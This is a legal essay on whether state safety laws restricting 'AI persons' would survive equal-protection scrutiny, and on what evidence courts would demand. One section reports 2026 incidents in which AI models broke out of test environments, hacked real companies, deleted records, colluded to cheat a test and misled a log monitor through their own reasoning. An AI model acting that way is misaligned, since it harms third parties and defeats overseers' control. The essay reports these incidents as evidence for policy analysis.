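But *Grutter* accepted periodic review in place of a fixed end date, and a legislature could write such a review into the law. For example, a ban on AI persons working with certain viruses could lapse after four years unless lawmakers found, from new tests, that the danger remained. The ban could also end early if every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers, and if testers posing as attackers repeatedly failed to get past the screening. A condition like this would also show the judge exactly what the state was measuring.

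A court applying strict scrutiny would probably require some form of review for an AI safety law, even if it did not require an expiration date. The state might object that a permanent danger justifies a permanent rule, as it does for fire codes. But fire codes do not classify people, and *Grutter* called for a time limit because racial classifications are themselves dangerous.

### How broadly should the state describe the danger?

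A state can describe the same law as protecting public safety, preventing human extinction or preventing the AI-assisted release of a pathogen, and its choice of description could easily decide the case.

| Stated interest | Could a court measure it? | What could it justify? |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | No, because almost any harm counts | Almost any law |
| Preventing human extinction | Barely, because it has never happened | Almost any law, however harsh |
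| Preventing AI-assisted release of a pathogen | Yes, through tests of ability and safeguards | Limits on dangerous biological work |

"Public safety" is too vague to be a compelling interest. In *Callais*, the Court repeated that governments have no compelling interest in remedying the effects of "societal discrimination" in general. They must identify specific instances of discrimination and work out "the precise scope of the injury". A state that said only that AI persons endanger the public would be citing a similarly general harm.

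Hardly anyone would deny that preventing human extinction is a compelling interest in the abstract, but the stakes are so large that they outweigh every other consideration. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance amounts to 80, more than the 50 deaths in the existing acts. By this arithmetic, a state could justify shutting down every AI person based on a risk that nobody could confirm or rule out. A judge who accepted the method could almost never rule against the government, so strict scrutiny would no longer be a test. Most judges would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

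The pathogen interest avoids both problems. Judges can hear evidence about which systems can help with which steps, and about whether the other safeguards work. But this interest justifies much less regulation. A state could not use it to defend requiring an off switch for an AI person that processes payrolls and knows no biology. A legislature that wants a broad law would have to name several dangers and write a provision for each. The existing acts' definition of catastrophic risk is a reasonable start, since it already lists several dangers separately.

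The state can also describe its interest too narrowly. If it claimed an interest in "preventing AI persons from running without an off-switch", it would only be restating the law. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Virginia*, a case about the men-only Virginia Military Institute. It reasoned that excluding women was essential to the state's purpose of providing single-sex education. The court recognised that this made the means and the end the same, and added a further test to compensate. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed its decision in 1996.

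### Restricting AI persons and exempting humans

Even a well-described interest may not count as compelling if the state ignores other threats to it. In 1987 a church of the Santeria religion, whose members sacrifice animals, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida. The city council responded with four ordinances against ritual killing, which it said would prevent cruelty and disease. But fishing, hunting, pest control and the killing of stray animals remained legal. Hunters could eat what they killed without having it inspected, and the ordinances did not cover restaurants' garbage.

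In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), a religious freedom case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down all four of the city's ordinances. It concluded that the city's real object was to suppress the Santeria religion. It also held that an interest is not compelling when a law "leaves appreciable damage to that supposedly vital interest unprohibited". The Court said the ordinances looked like a ban that society would impose on Santeria worshippers "but not upon itself".

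Suppose a state forbids AI persons from making flu viruses more contagious but lets human virologists do it. The virus is equally dangerous whoever makes it, so an AI person would say that humans had imposed a rule on AI persons but not on themselves.

The state would rely on *Williams-Yulee*, which upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign contributions. A candidate who had mailed voters a request for money pointed out that Florida let candidates' committees ask for contributions and let candidates thank the donors, which seemed about as harmful. The Court replied that policymakers "may focus on their most pressing concerns". Leaving conduct out of a law raises doubts only if that conduct affects the state's interest "in a comparable way", and the Court thought that a personal request from a future judge created a different and more severe risk. It also noted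 that the ban had no exceptions.

The state would have to show that human virologists are less dangerous than AI ones. It might well succeed, because an AI person might run 1,000 copies of itself on a project at once, while a human takes years to train and can work in only one laboratory at a time. Federal law also regulates human virologists to some extent, by requiring laboratories to register before they handle certain pathogens.

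The same argument would be weaker for other dangerous jobs. If one operator runs a chemical plant, a mistake releases the same gas whether the operator is a human or an AI. Unless the state could show that AI persons make more or worse mistakes, a rule that applied only to AI operators would look like a preference for humans.

The most damaging exemption would be for humans who use AI tools. The assumption of personhood covers only some AI systems, and others would remain property. If a law barred an AI person from designing a flu virus but let a human do it with an equally capable system that is not a person, it would leave most of the danger in place. Such a law would be very hard to explain except as a restriction on AI persons because they are AI. The state could fix this by banning everyone from designing the virus, which might also spare the law from heightened scrutiny.

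### The actual purpose

Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest, and public safety would very likely qualify if the state tied it to an identifiable danger. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court accepted keeping Americans' data from China as important enough, and preventing mass casualties is surely no less important. The test stated in *Virginia* does not require the harm to be imminent or the law to have an end point. It is less clear whether the interest must be measurable. According to Anderson, the Harvard majority demanded an "exceedingly persuasive justification," a phrase from the sex-discrimination cases, and required that judges be able to measure it. An AI person could argue that measurability is therefore required under intermediate scrutiny too, but a court would probably confine that requirement to race cases.

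The bigger obstacle is that the state must rely on lawmakers' actual purpose, which has to be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation". Virginia argued that its men-only college added to the variety of education in the state, but the Court found no historical evidence that Virginia had founded the college in 1839, or kept women out since, for that reason.

Suppose a legislature bars AI persons from dispatching freight trains. At the hearings, nearly every supporter of the bill talks about saving human dispatchers' jobs. When an AI person sues, the state's lawyers argue that the ban prevents cyberattacks. That argument would be good enough under rational-basis review. But the state would probably lose under intermediate scrutiny, even if the risk of cyberattacks were real, because safety would have to be one of the legislature's actual reasons for the ban,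 though probably not the only one.

The state also could not safely defend the ban as job protection. In *Goesaert v. Cleary* (1948), the Court let Michigan deny bartending licences to most women, and refused to consider whether male bartenders wanted the work for themselves. The majority in *Virginia* cited that decision as an example of how states may no longer use sex classifications.

### Keeping humans in charge

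A legislature might want humans to have the final say over AI persons even where nobody's life depends on it. This interest is separate from safety and much riskier to rely on. The *Virginia* majority held that a state may not use sex classifications to "create or perpetuate the legal, social, and economic inferiority of women". If the same rule protected AI persons, it would forbid a law whose purpose was to keep them subordinate.

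The *Virginia* opinion cites a precedent that could weaken the state's case, *Kirchberg v. Feenstra* (1981). Louisiana law had made a husband "head and master" of the property he owned jointly with his wife, so he could dispose of it without her consent. The Court held that the law was invalid. Someone may have to decide when two owners disagree, but that does not explain why it should always be the husband. The same objection would apply to a law that always gave humans the last word over AIs.

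The state's best response is that human control is a way of keeping people alive. Humans need to be able to correct an AI person's serious errors, and they may not get a second chance once they have lost control. The existing acts take roughly this approach, since they treat a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk only if the escape could contribute to large-scale harm.

A court could test whether a law's purpose was really safety by asking what the state would do if human control made people less safe. Suppose a law requires a human to approve every ambulance that an AI person dispatches, and data later show that delays and errors cause twelve deaths a year with human approval and nine without it. If the state kept the rule because human approval guarded against a rare but much larger failure, and had evidence for that, it would be defending a safety interest. If it kept the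 rule because humans ought to be in charge, the court would have good reason to compare the rule with Louisiana's.

Self-government may be an exception. Laws that classify by citizenship often get strict scrutiny, but states can reserve voting for citizens, and in *Foley v. Connelie* (1978) the Supreme Court let New York require its state troopers to be citizens. A state could argue that a human political community may likewise reserve its elections and highest offices for humans. The analogy is imperfect because many noncitizens can become citizens, but an AI person can never become human. It would also do little to justify most safety laws, because work such as dispatching ambulances and processing payrolls doesn't involve governing.

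## What evidence would a court demand, and what record would legislators need?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a legislature that wants to prevent one has to act on a forecast. In cases about race and the content of speech, courts have demanded solid evidence and ruled against the government when that evidence was ambiguous, but in cases about cable television, terrorism and foreign spying, they have let Congress rely on reasonable predictions. Judging from these cases, courts reviewing a law that singled out AI persons would demand solid evidence under strict scrutiny and be more willing to accept reasonable predictions under intermediate scrutiny.

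### Five findings that failed

In 1983 the city of Richmond, Virginia, began requiring its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. Half of Richmond's residents were Black, yet minority-owned businesses had won only 0.67% of its main contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down in *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989) because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for concluding that it had discrimination to remedy.

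The trial judge relied on five facts to uphold the plan, and the Supreme Court found all five inadequate. Each fact has a counterpart in debates about AI.

| Richmond's evidence | Why it failed | A counterpart for an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| The plan called itself remedial | A stated good purpose carries little or no weight | A preamble declaring that AI persons endanger the public |
| Supporters said the industry discriminated | They offered conclusions without specifics | Witnesses who call AI dangerous without saying which systems or how |
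| Minority firms won 0.67% of contracts in a city that was half Black | The city should have compared them with the number of qualified firms, which it did not know | A count of AI incidents with no figure for how much work AI persons do |
| Contractors' associations had few minority members | Discrimination was only one of many possible explanations | Bad behaviour in a test that the test's design might explain |
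| Congress had found discrimination nationwide | Congress itself had recognised that the problem varied from place to place | A federal report on AI risk in general |

Comparing the risks posed by AI persons and humans would probably cause the most trouble, because raw counts can mislead. Suppose AI persons cause 30 of the 100 serious security breaches at a state's hospitals in one year but do 60% of the hospitals' network administration. They then cause far fewer breaches than humans for the amount of work they do.

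The objection to using findings from other places would be weaker for AI. Richmond's city manager had described discrimination in Pittsburgh, which proved little about builders in Richmond. But a model that runs in both cities has the same weights in each, so a state could reasonably rely on tests done elsewhere, as long as they covered the systems its law covers.

Lawmakers would need this evidence before they voted. In *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996), a case about racial voting districts, the Supreme Court held that a state must have a strong basis in evidence before it uses a racial classification. A state that commissioned its first study after an AI person sued over a broad AI law would be too late, at least if courts applied the race cases strictly.

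*Croson* was about remedying past discrimination, and a safety law aims to prevent future harm, so courts might not apply the same formula word for word, but the reasoning behind it would still apply. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that courts usually defer to a legislature's fact-finding, but that "blind judicial deference" has no place when lawmakers use a suspect classification. It cited a dissent from *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) for that point. The majority in *Korematsu* had accepted the army's judgment that Japanese Americans on the West Coast posed a security risk as a group, and the Court disowned the decision in 2018. A judge who knew that history would be wary of another official prediction that a group is dangerous.

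### Proving causation

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court majority applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content. The state had to identify an "actual problem", and it admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children.

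The state relied instead on psychological studies. One found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The majority replied that nearly all of the research showed only correlation, and that the effects were tiny. The state's main expert had also admitted finding the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons or looked at a picture of a gun.

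California argued that its legislature could choose between competing studies and predict that violent video games were harmful. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it allows such leniency under intermediate scrutiny, but that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Alito, who would have struck the law down for vagueness, wrote that he was not sure whether video games differed from other media. The majority replied that if he was unsure, the law plainly failed strict scrutiny.

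Some AI safety research is open to the same criticism. A state might show that AI persons give deceptive answers to 20% of the questions in a laboratory test, and cite this as proof that they would sabotage a power grid. Those answers are about as far from sabotage as filling in a missing letter is from assault. A test in which AI persons sabotaged a replica of the grid's control system would be much better evidence. The state would also want to know how human operators behaved in the same test, since California lost partly because cartoons had the same effect as games.

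Researchers could study the effects of violent games because children had been playing them for years, but nobody can study the aftermath of a catastrophe that has not happened. This difference should help the state, since a court might accept evidence of how the harm would come about in place of evidence that it had. Justice Alito's concurrence, which Chief Justice Roberts joined, offers some support because it urged caution about new technology and warned against hastily dismissing legislators' judgment. But a concurrence is not binding, and the majority answered that the studies were about the new technology and still proved too little.

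### When courts accept a prediction

In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and close. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to this requirement in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). The lead opinion said that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, since lawmakers often have to act before complete evidence exists.

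Despite this deference, the government had to produce evidence. The Court sent the case back because the record was too thin, and the two sides spent another 18 months adding to it. In 1997 the Court upheld the law five to four. It asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and did not try to decide whether the prediction was correct.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) went further and did not require hard proof that the speech at issue would contribute to attacks. Federal law forbids material support for foreign terrorist organisations, and the plaintiffs wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to pursue its aims peacefully through international law. The government argued that even this help would free resources for violence and make the group look respectable. Six justices upheld the law as applied to the training, using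 a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny but not calling it strict scrutiny.

In the most recent example, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a federal law that effectively banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The Court assumed that the law burdened free speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or how China might use it, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because the country had better ways to spy.

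The Court accepted the government's prediction even though China might never have used TikTok in this way. The evidence included:

- Chinese laws that require companies to help with intelligence work and hand over data
- China's years of collecting data on Americans by other means
- a congressional report and a draft security agreement describing TikTok's data collection, down to users' keystroke patterns

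The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could reasonably infer from this evidence that China might exploit the company. The evidence did not have to show that China would do so.

The federal appeals court in Washington had already upheld the law, assuming that strict scrutiny applied. It found the government's security interests compelling and the law narrowly tailored. That ruling may be the most useful precedent for a state defending an AI law, because it shows that a law can survive strict scrutiny when the government predicts a harm that has not happened.

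### Why an AI law might not get the same deference

Under *Brown*, courts give legislatures the deference described in *Turner* only when they apply intermediate scrutiny. A state seeking deference under strict scrutiny would have to rely on *Humanitarian Law Project* and the appeals court's decision about TikTok. Both cases concerned foreign adversaries. The federal government has secret intelligence about them and the main constitutional responsibility for dealing with them, while states have no comparable authority over foreign affairs or national defence. A California legislator also knows no more than a judge about China's intentions, and may know less about an AI system than its developer does.

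The Supreme Court also stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Wang and Lee, in *The Exception That Persists*, read the decision as lowering the evidence the government needs once it invokes national security, and warn against extending that reasoning to cases that don't involve national security. A state law on AI persons who drive lorries would be such a case.

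These were all speech cases. In *Johnson v. California*, where the state sorted prisoners by race, the Court refused to give prison officials their usual deference despite their expertise in safety. If protection for AI persons followed the race cases, a state's safety experts should expect the same treatment.

Congress would be in a better position than a state, especially if its law covered AI persons whose weights or instructions a foreign adversary controlled. That would be close to the facts of *TikTok*, though a federal law covering every AI person in the country would be much further from them.

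Under intermediate scrutiny, by contrast, a state would have a good chance of getting something like *Turner*'s deference to lawmakers' predictions. The 2026 sports decision, which upheld sex classifications despite disputed science, supports this view. The state would still need substantial evidence, and it could rely only on predictions its lawmakers had actually made.

### Multiplying by eight billion

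A state with thin evidence might argue that it doesn't need strong evidence because the possible harm is so large. The best-known precedent for this argument is *Dennis v. United States* (1951), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government.

The lead opinion adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who had written the appeals court's decision. Courts should weigh the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the restriction on speech. Hand had used a similar formula for accidents, under which a barge owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. If *P* is the probability of a harm, *G* its gravity and *B* the burden of preventing it, the government may act when

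*P* × *G* > *B*.

Suppose one law would eliminate a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another would eliminate a 90% chance of killing ten people. The expected deaths are:

- 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000
- 0.9 × 10 = 9

By this measure, the first law is nearly 900,000 times as valuable as the second. That is not absurd, because if somebody had measured a 0.1% chance of human extinction, governments should take it extremely seriously.

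Nobody has measured the chance of extinction, and even a tiny chance would outweigh the nine deaths. A state could therefore justify almost any burden on AI persons as long as its expert would not say the chance was zero. *Dennis* shows how little probability the formula can require, since under its lead opinion Congress could prevent even an attempted revolution that was doomed from the outset.

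An AI person could use the same arithmetic against the law. It might argue that AI persons help to detect new diseases, and that restricting them would raise the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. By that estimate, the law would save 8 million expected lives but lose 16 million. The judge would have to choose between two estimates that neither side could support with evidence.

A federal judge once restricted speech largely because the possible harm was so great. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead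 to nuclear war, and the people killed would lose their freedom of speech along with their lives. He issued a preliminary injunction. The government abandoned the case later that year, after a newspaper published similar information.

*Progressive* is only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed its reasoning. The judge also had to guess much less than a court assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe would. Several countries had already exploded hydrogen bombs, so nobody doubted that they worked. The main uncertainty was whether the article would speed up another country's programme, and the judge had sworn statements from scientists and officials about that.

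A court could keep the multiplication from justifying everything by ignoring harms below some minimum probability. The Supreme Court did roughly this for political advocacy in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish advocacy only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, however serious that action would be. Few people would want a government to wait until extinction was likely, so the minimum for extinction would have to be far lower. But a minimum of, say, one in 10,000 would achieve little if the state's expert could simply estimate one in 9,000.

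A minimum standard of evidence seems more workable. The state would have to support each step between the AI person and the harm with observations or experiments before the court considered how many people might die. Say the path to extinction has four steps:

1. An AI person tries to design a lethal virus (50%).
2. The design works (20%).
3. Someone makes and releases the virus (10%).
4. It kills everyone (10%).

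If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, they multiply to 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths. But if the last figure is a guess and the true value is 0.001%, expected deaths fall to 800. A judge who saw these steps could ask for evidence about the fourth, or could decide that the state had proved a danger of many deaths but not of extinction.

No court has explicitly adopted this rule, but *Croson*'s "strong basis in evidence" and *Brown*'s "actual problem" already require something similar. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably demand that much evidence before letting the size of the harm make up for a low probability.

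### The break-ins of 2026

The strongest recent evidence of AI systems causing harm on their own comes from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computers. The models were told that they had no internet access and were asked to find hidden information on a fictional target, but a configuration error had left them connected.

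Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. A third model stopped once it realised its environment was real.

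When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away signs that the systems were real and recklessly kept pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

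Other developers had similar incidents. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's model guessed login details and entered three websites that it took to be part of its test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error too. OpenAI's case is harder to blame on the setup because, according to Reuters, an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Fortune (2026) adds that two OpenAI models used an internal message board to help each other and broke into Hugging Face, the AI model host, while trying to cheat on a test.

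The incidents would help a state because they happened to real organisations. Unlike California in *Brown*, the state would not be relying only on laboratory measures. The incidents also involved four developers, so they are hard to dismiss as one company's mistake. The misconfigured test does not explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

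They prove much less about AI persons as a class. To see how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated version of the task, ran it 150 times on Mythos 5, and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
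| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

If models from one company range from 12% to 82%, a judge can infer fairly little about how a system will behave from the fact that it is an AI. (Whether danger from some AI systems can justify a rule for all of them is a question of how closely the law fits.) The models' ranking also changes with the task. In a simulation of ordinary software work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its restricted environment in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

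An AI person's lawyer would have other objections. Anthropic itself warns that the percentages are probably too high, because the program running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the original four. The state could answer that a first scan flagged only about 2% of those transcripts for possible signs of internet access, so most of the models in them had little opportunity to attack anyone.

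The record also lacks a human comparison. Human security testers sometimes attack the wrong target when their instructions are vague, but none of these accounts measures how often. Without that figure, the state would repeat Richmond's mistake. We also don't know whether Mythos 5 or Gemini would count as an AI person. If courts recognised only systems with some further quality, such as the capacity to suffer, the state would need evidence about systems with that quality or a good reason to think they behave like the others.

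Finally, nobody died in these incidents, and they provide almost no evidence for the several further steps between a stolen password and the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the existing state acts. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards before "a more consequential incident". The letter would help to show that lawmakers' actual purpose was safety, but it would carry about as much weight as the speeches in Richmond as evidence that a worse incident is coming.

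### Disagreement among experts

The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers more kinds of danger than the break-ins involved. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This finding is useful to a legislature because it concerns a specific harm. But failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than showing that it exists, and under *Brown* the state would lose if it could offer nothing firmer.

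Loss of control means that AI systems operate beyond anyone's ability to stop them. The report found that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore do well on a test only because it recognised the test, or badly because it judged that nothing was at stake. The report appeared in February, before the break-ins became public, so lawmakers would need to update it.

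Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Later progress in AI has probably changed many of the participants' minds, but their estimates still illustrate the legal problem. With 8 billion people, the estimates imply 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. The disagreement wouldn't matter under *Dennis*'s formula, because either number could justify nearly any law. A judge who wanted evidence would ask what the estimates were based on, and neither group could point to anything it had measured.

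Expert disagreement about the probability of catastrophe would not necessarily defeat the state. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would not have to prove its view correct, as long as substantial evidence supported it. Under strict scrutiny, it should avoid relying on the overall probability of catastrophe. Experts who disagree about extinction may still agree that a certain system can break into a hospital network, and a law about hospital networks needs evidence only of that capability.

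### A checklist for lawmakers

Suppose a state wants to stop AI persons from running security tests on internet-connected machines unless a live monitor can block their actions. Lawmakers would need to put roughly the following in the legislative record before voting.

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| The specific harm | Deaths and injuries when an attack shuts down a hospital or water supply, with figures from past shutdowns |
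| The causal path | Evidence that AI persons reach outside systems, get in, and can disable essential services |
| Evidence by type of system | Results for every type the bill covers, including the safest, and for human testers doing the same work |
| Alternatives considered | Less burdensome measures, and test results showing where they fail |
| Contrary evidence answered | A reply to the strongest studies and witnesses on the other side |
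| A review date | A date by which the rule lapses unless new tests justify it |

In the 2026 incidents, models gained access to real systems and, in one case, deleted records. This would be evidence for part of the causal path. Lawmakers would still have to commission tests on a replica hospital network to find out whether such an attack could disable a real one. The incident reports that California already collects, and that New York and Illinois will collect, could provide more evidence.

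For alternatives, Richmond lost partly because it had considered none. Congress did much better with TikTok. As Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *TikTok*, the government had spent years negotiating with the company, and the record explained why a warning to users or a ban on sending data abroad would not work. Here, the obvious alternatives are to disconnect the test machines, write clearer instructions or check the logs afterwards. Anthropic's findings bear on all three:

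- Disconnecting the machines should work, but in these incidents a configuration error left them online.
- Clearer instructions would help with some models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, but Mythos 5 mostly ignored signs that it might cause real harm.
- A monitor that checked the logs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

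An AI person would reply that the last result suggests an easy way to improve the monitor, and that newer models cause less trouble. The record should address both points and include an assessment by someone other than the developer. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents.

Some evidence may be too dangerous to publish, especially if a law concerns viruses. In *TikTok*, the justices relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. Lawmakers could publish the success rates and the general method and let the challenger's lawyers and experts see the details under a court order.

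With all six items, the state would probably have enough evidence under intermediate scrutiny, even if experts disagreed about how often an attack would kill anyone. Under strict scrutiny, the outcome could easily depend on the replica tests. If AI persons broke into the network but never managed to disable it, the state would have strong evidence of theft but could only guess about deaths.

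## Can a danger found in some members justify rules for the whole class?

A state that can prove some AI persons are dangerous still has to explain why its law covers the others. Lawyers call a law overinclusive when it reaches people who do not pose the danger. Judging from past cases about human groups, evidence about some AI persons would seldom justify a rule for all of them under strict scrutiny, and would often fall short under intermediate scrutiny. Test results from one model could more easily justify a rule for all of its copies, because copies resemble each other far more closely than members of any human group.

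### Two per cent of young men

In the 1970s Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state used statistics to argue that this would reduce drunk driving. The most relevant figures in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Craig v. Boren* (1976) were the drunk-driving arrest rates for people aged 18 to 20, which were 2% for men and 0.18% for women.

Those percentages probably cover arrests for drunkenness as well as drunk driving. The opinion lists 427 men and 24 women arrested for drunk driving, a ratio of nearly 18 to 1, but the ratio between 2% and 0.18% is about 11 to 1. Adding the arrests for drunkenness gives 1,393 men and 126 women, which is also about 11 to 1. The share of young men arrested for drunk driving alone was probably closer to 0.6%.

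On either reading the difference between the sexes was large. The Court still struck the law down under intermediate scrutiny, calling a correlation of 2% an "unduly tenuous 'fit'". The same arrests give very different impressions depending on the question:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Of the young people arrested, how many were men? | 92% |
| How much likelier were young men to be arrested than young women? | 11 times |
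| Of all young men, how many were arrested? | 2% |

The first two answers made Oklahoma's law look sensible. The third mattered most to the Court because the law applied to all young men, including the 98% whom police had not arrested. Justice Stevens wrote separately that the state could not justify "visiting the sins of the 2% on the 98%".

The law and the evidence for it had other problems. Police may have arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. In a roadside survey, 14.6% of male drivers under 20 had alcohol in their blood, compared with 11.5% of female drivers. None of the surveys measured the danger of this particular beer, which Oklahoma itself classed as non-intoxicating. A man of 19 could also legally drink the beer if a woman of 19 bought it for him. *Craig* therefore doesn't show that a well-designed law would fail at 5% or 10%. But the U.S. Supreme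 Court observed that it had struck down earlier sex classifications that rested on "far more predictive" relationships.

A footnote explains why the justices distrusted even accurate averages. Surveys had found that drinking habits differed by race and religion. If such figures were enough to justify a law, a state might let Black teenagers drink but not white teenagers, since fewer Black teenagers drank heavily.

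Suppose AI persons are eleven times as likely as human network administrators to break into an outside system, but only 2% of AI persons ever do it. A ban on all AI administrators would be much like Oklahoma's law. Under *Craig*, when sex predicts a trait poorly, legislatures must either stop classifying people by sex or adopt procedures to find out when the generalisation is true. A state would probably face the same choice with AI persons.

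### Plague in San Francisco

Two cases from 1900 involved a far deadlier danger. That May, San Francisco's board of health declared that bubonic plague had reached the city. Officials stopped Chinese residents from leaving unless they accepted an injection called the Haffkine Prophylactic, and the federal surgeon general told transport companies to refuse "Asiatics" who had no certificate. Everyone else could come and go freely. About 25,000 of the city's 350,000 residents were Chinese.

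Federal judge Morrow (1900) blocked the order in *Wong Wai v. Williamson*. The officials' lawyer had suggested that Chinese people were more liable to catch plague, but offered no evidence. The officials had not declared any house or block infected, and they ignored whether a person had been exposed. The injection was also the wrong treatment for people leaving an infected city. According to the surgeon general's own instructions, it protected people before exposure, so it made sense for those entering the city, but it could kill someone already infected.

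On 29 May the board tried again by quarantining twelve blocks of Chinatown, where it attributed nine deaths to plague. The order covered everyone in the district on paper, but officials drew the quarantine line behind certain houses to exempt residents who were not Chinese. Jew Ho, a grocer whose customers could no longer reach his shop, sued on behalf of more than 10,000 Chinese residents.

In *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, Morrow (1900) ended this quarantine as well. An ordinary quarantine closes off a house or a ship to expose as few people as possible to the disease. This one confined some 10,000 people together and let them mix, including people from blocks where nobody had died, so it was more likely to spread plague than to stop it. Officials said Chinese residents might infect one another, but the judge did not accept this as a reason to exempt their non-Chinese neighbours.

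Morrow believed the doctors who testified that there was no plague, but he left that question to the board. He thought the board should act even on a suspicion, and he let it quarantine any house where it suspected plague. The doctors were wrong, and plague killed more than 100 people in San Francisco by 1904. Although Morrow had misjudged the danger, his order still allowed measures that could contain it.

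These rulings came from trial courts and are much older than the modern tests, but their reasoning would still apply quite well to AI persons. Suppose a message spreads through a state's hospitals and hijacks any AI system that reads it. An order to isolate every machine that received the message would be based on exposure. But an order to move all the state's AI persons onto one shared network would repeat both of the board's mistakes, because it would ignore exposure and help the message spread.

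### An unknown number of disloyal people

In 1942, the United States imposed a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast and then removed them from the region. In *Hirabayashi v. United States*, Chief Justice Stone (1943) upheld the curfew because what the military knew "afforded a rational basis" for it. That standard is close to the most lenient test, even though the order classified people by ancestry.

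The U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) then upheld the removal. The majority had "no doubt" that most of the people removed were loyal, but it relied on the presence of an "unascertained number" who were disloyal and on the military's claim that nobody could immediately separate them from the rest. As further support, it noted that about 5,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry had later refused to swear unqualified allegiance. They were about 7% of the roughly 70,000 such citizens the army had removed, and the government had asked them after locking them up.

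On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the Court ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a citizen who the government admitted was loyal. The justices ruled on the ground that Congress and the president had not authorised her detention, not on equal protection. But they reasoned that holding a loyal citizen does nothing to prevent spying or sabotage. Once the government had accepted that a particular person was loyal, it could no longer justify detaining her by the difficulty of telling loyal people from disloyal ones.

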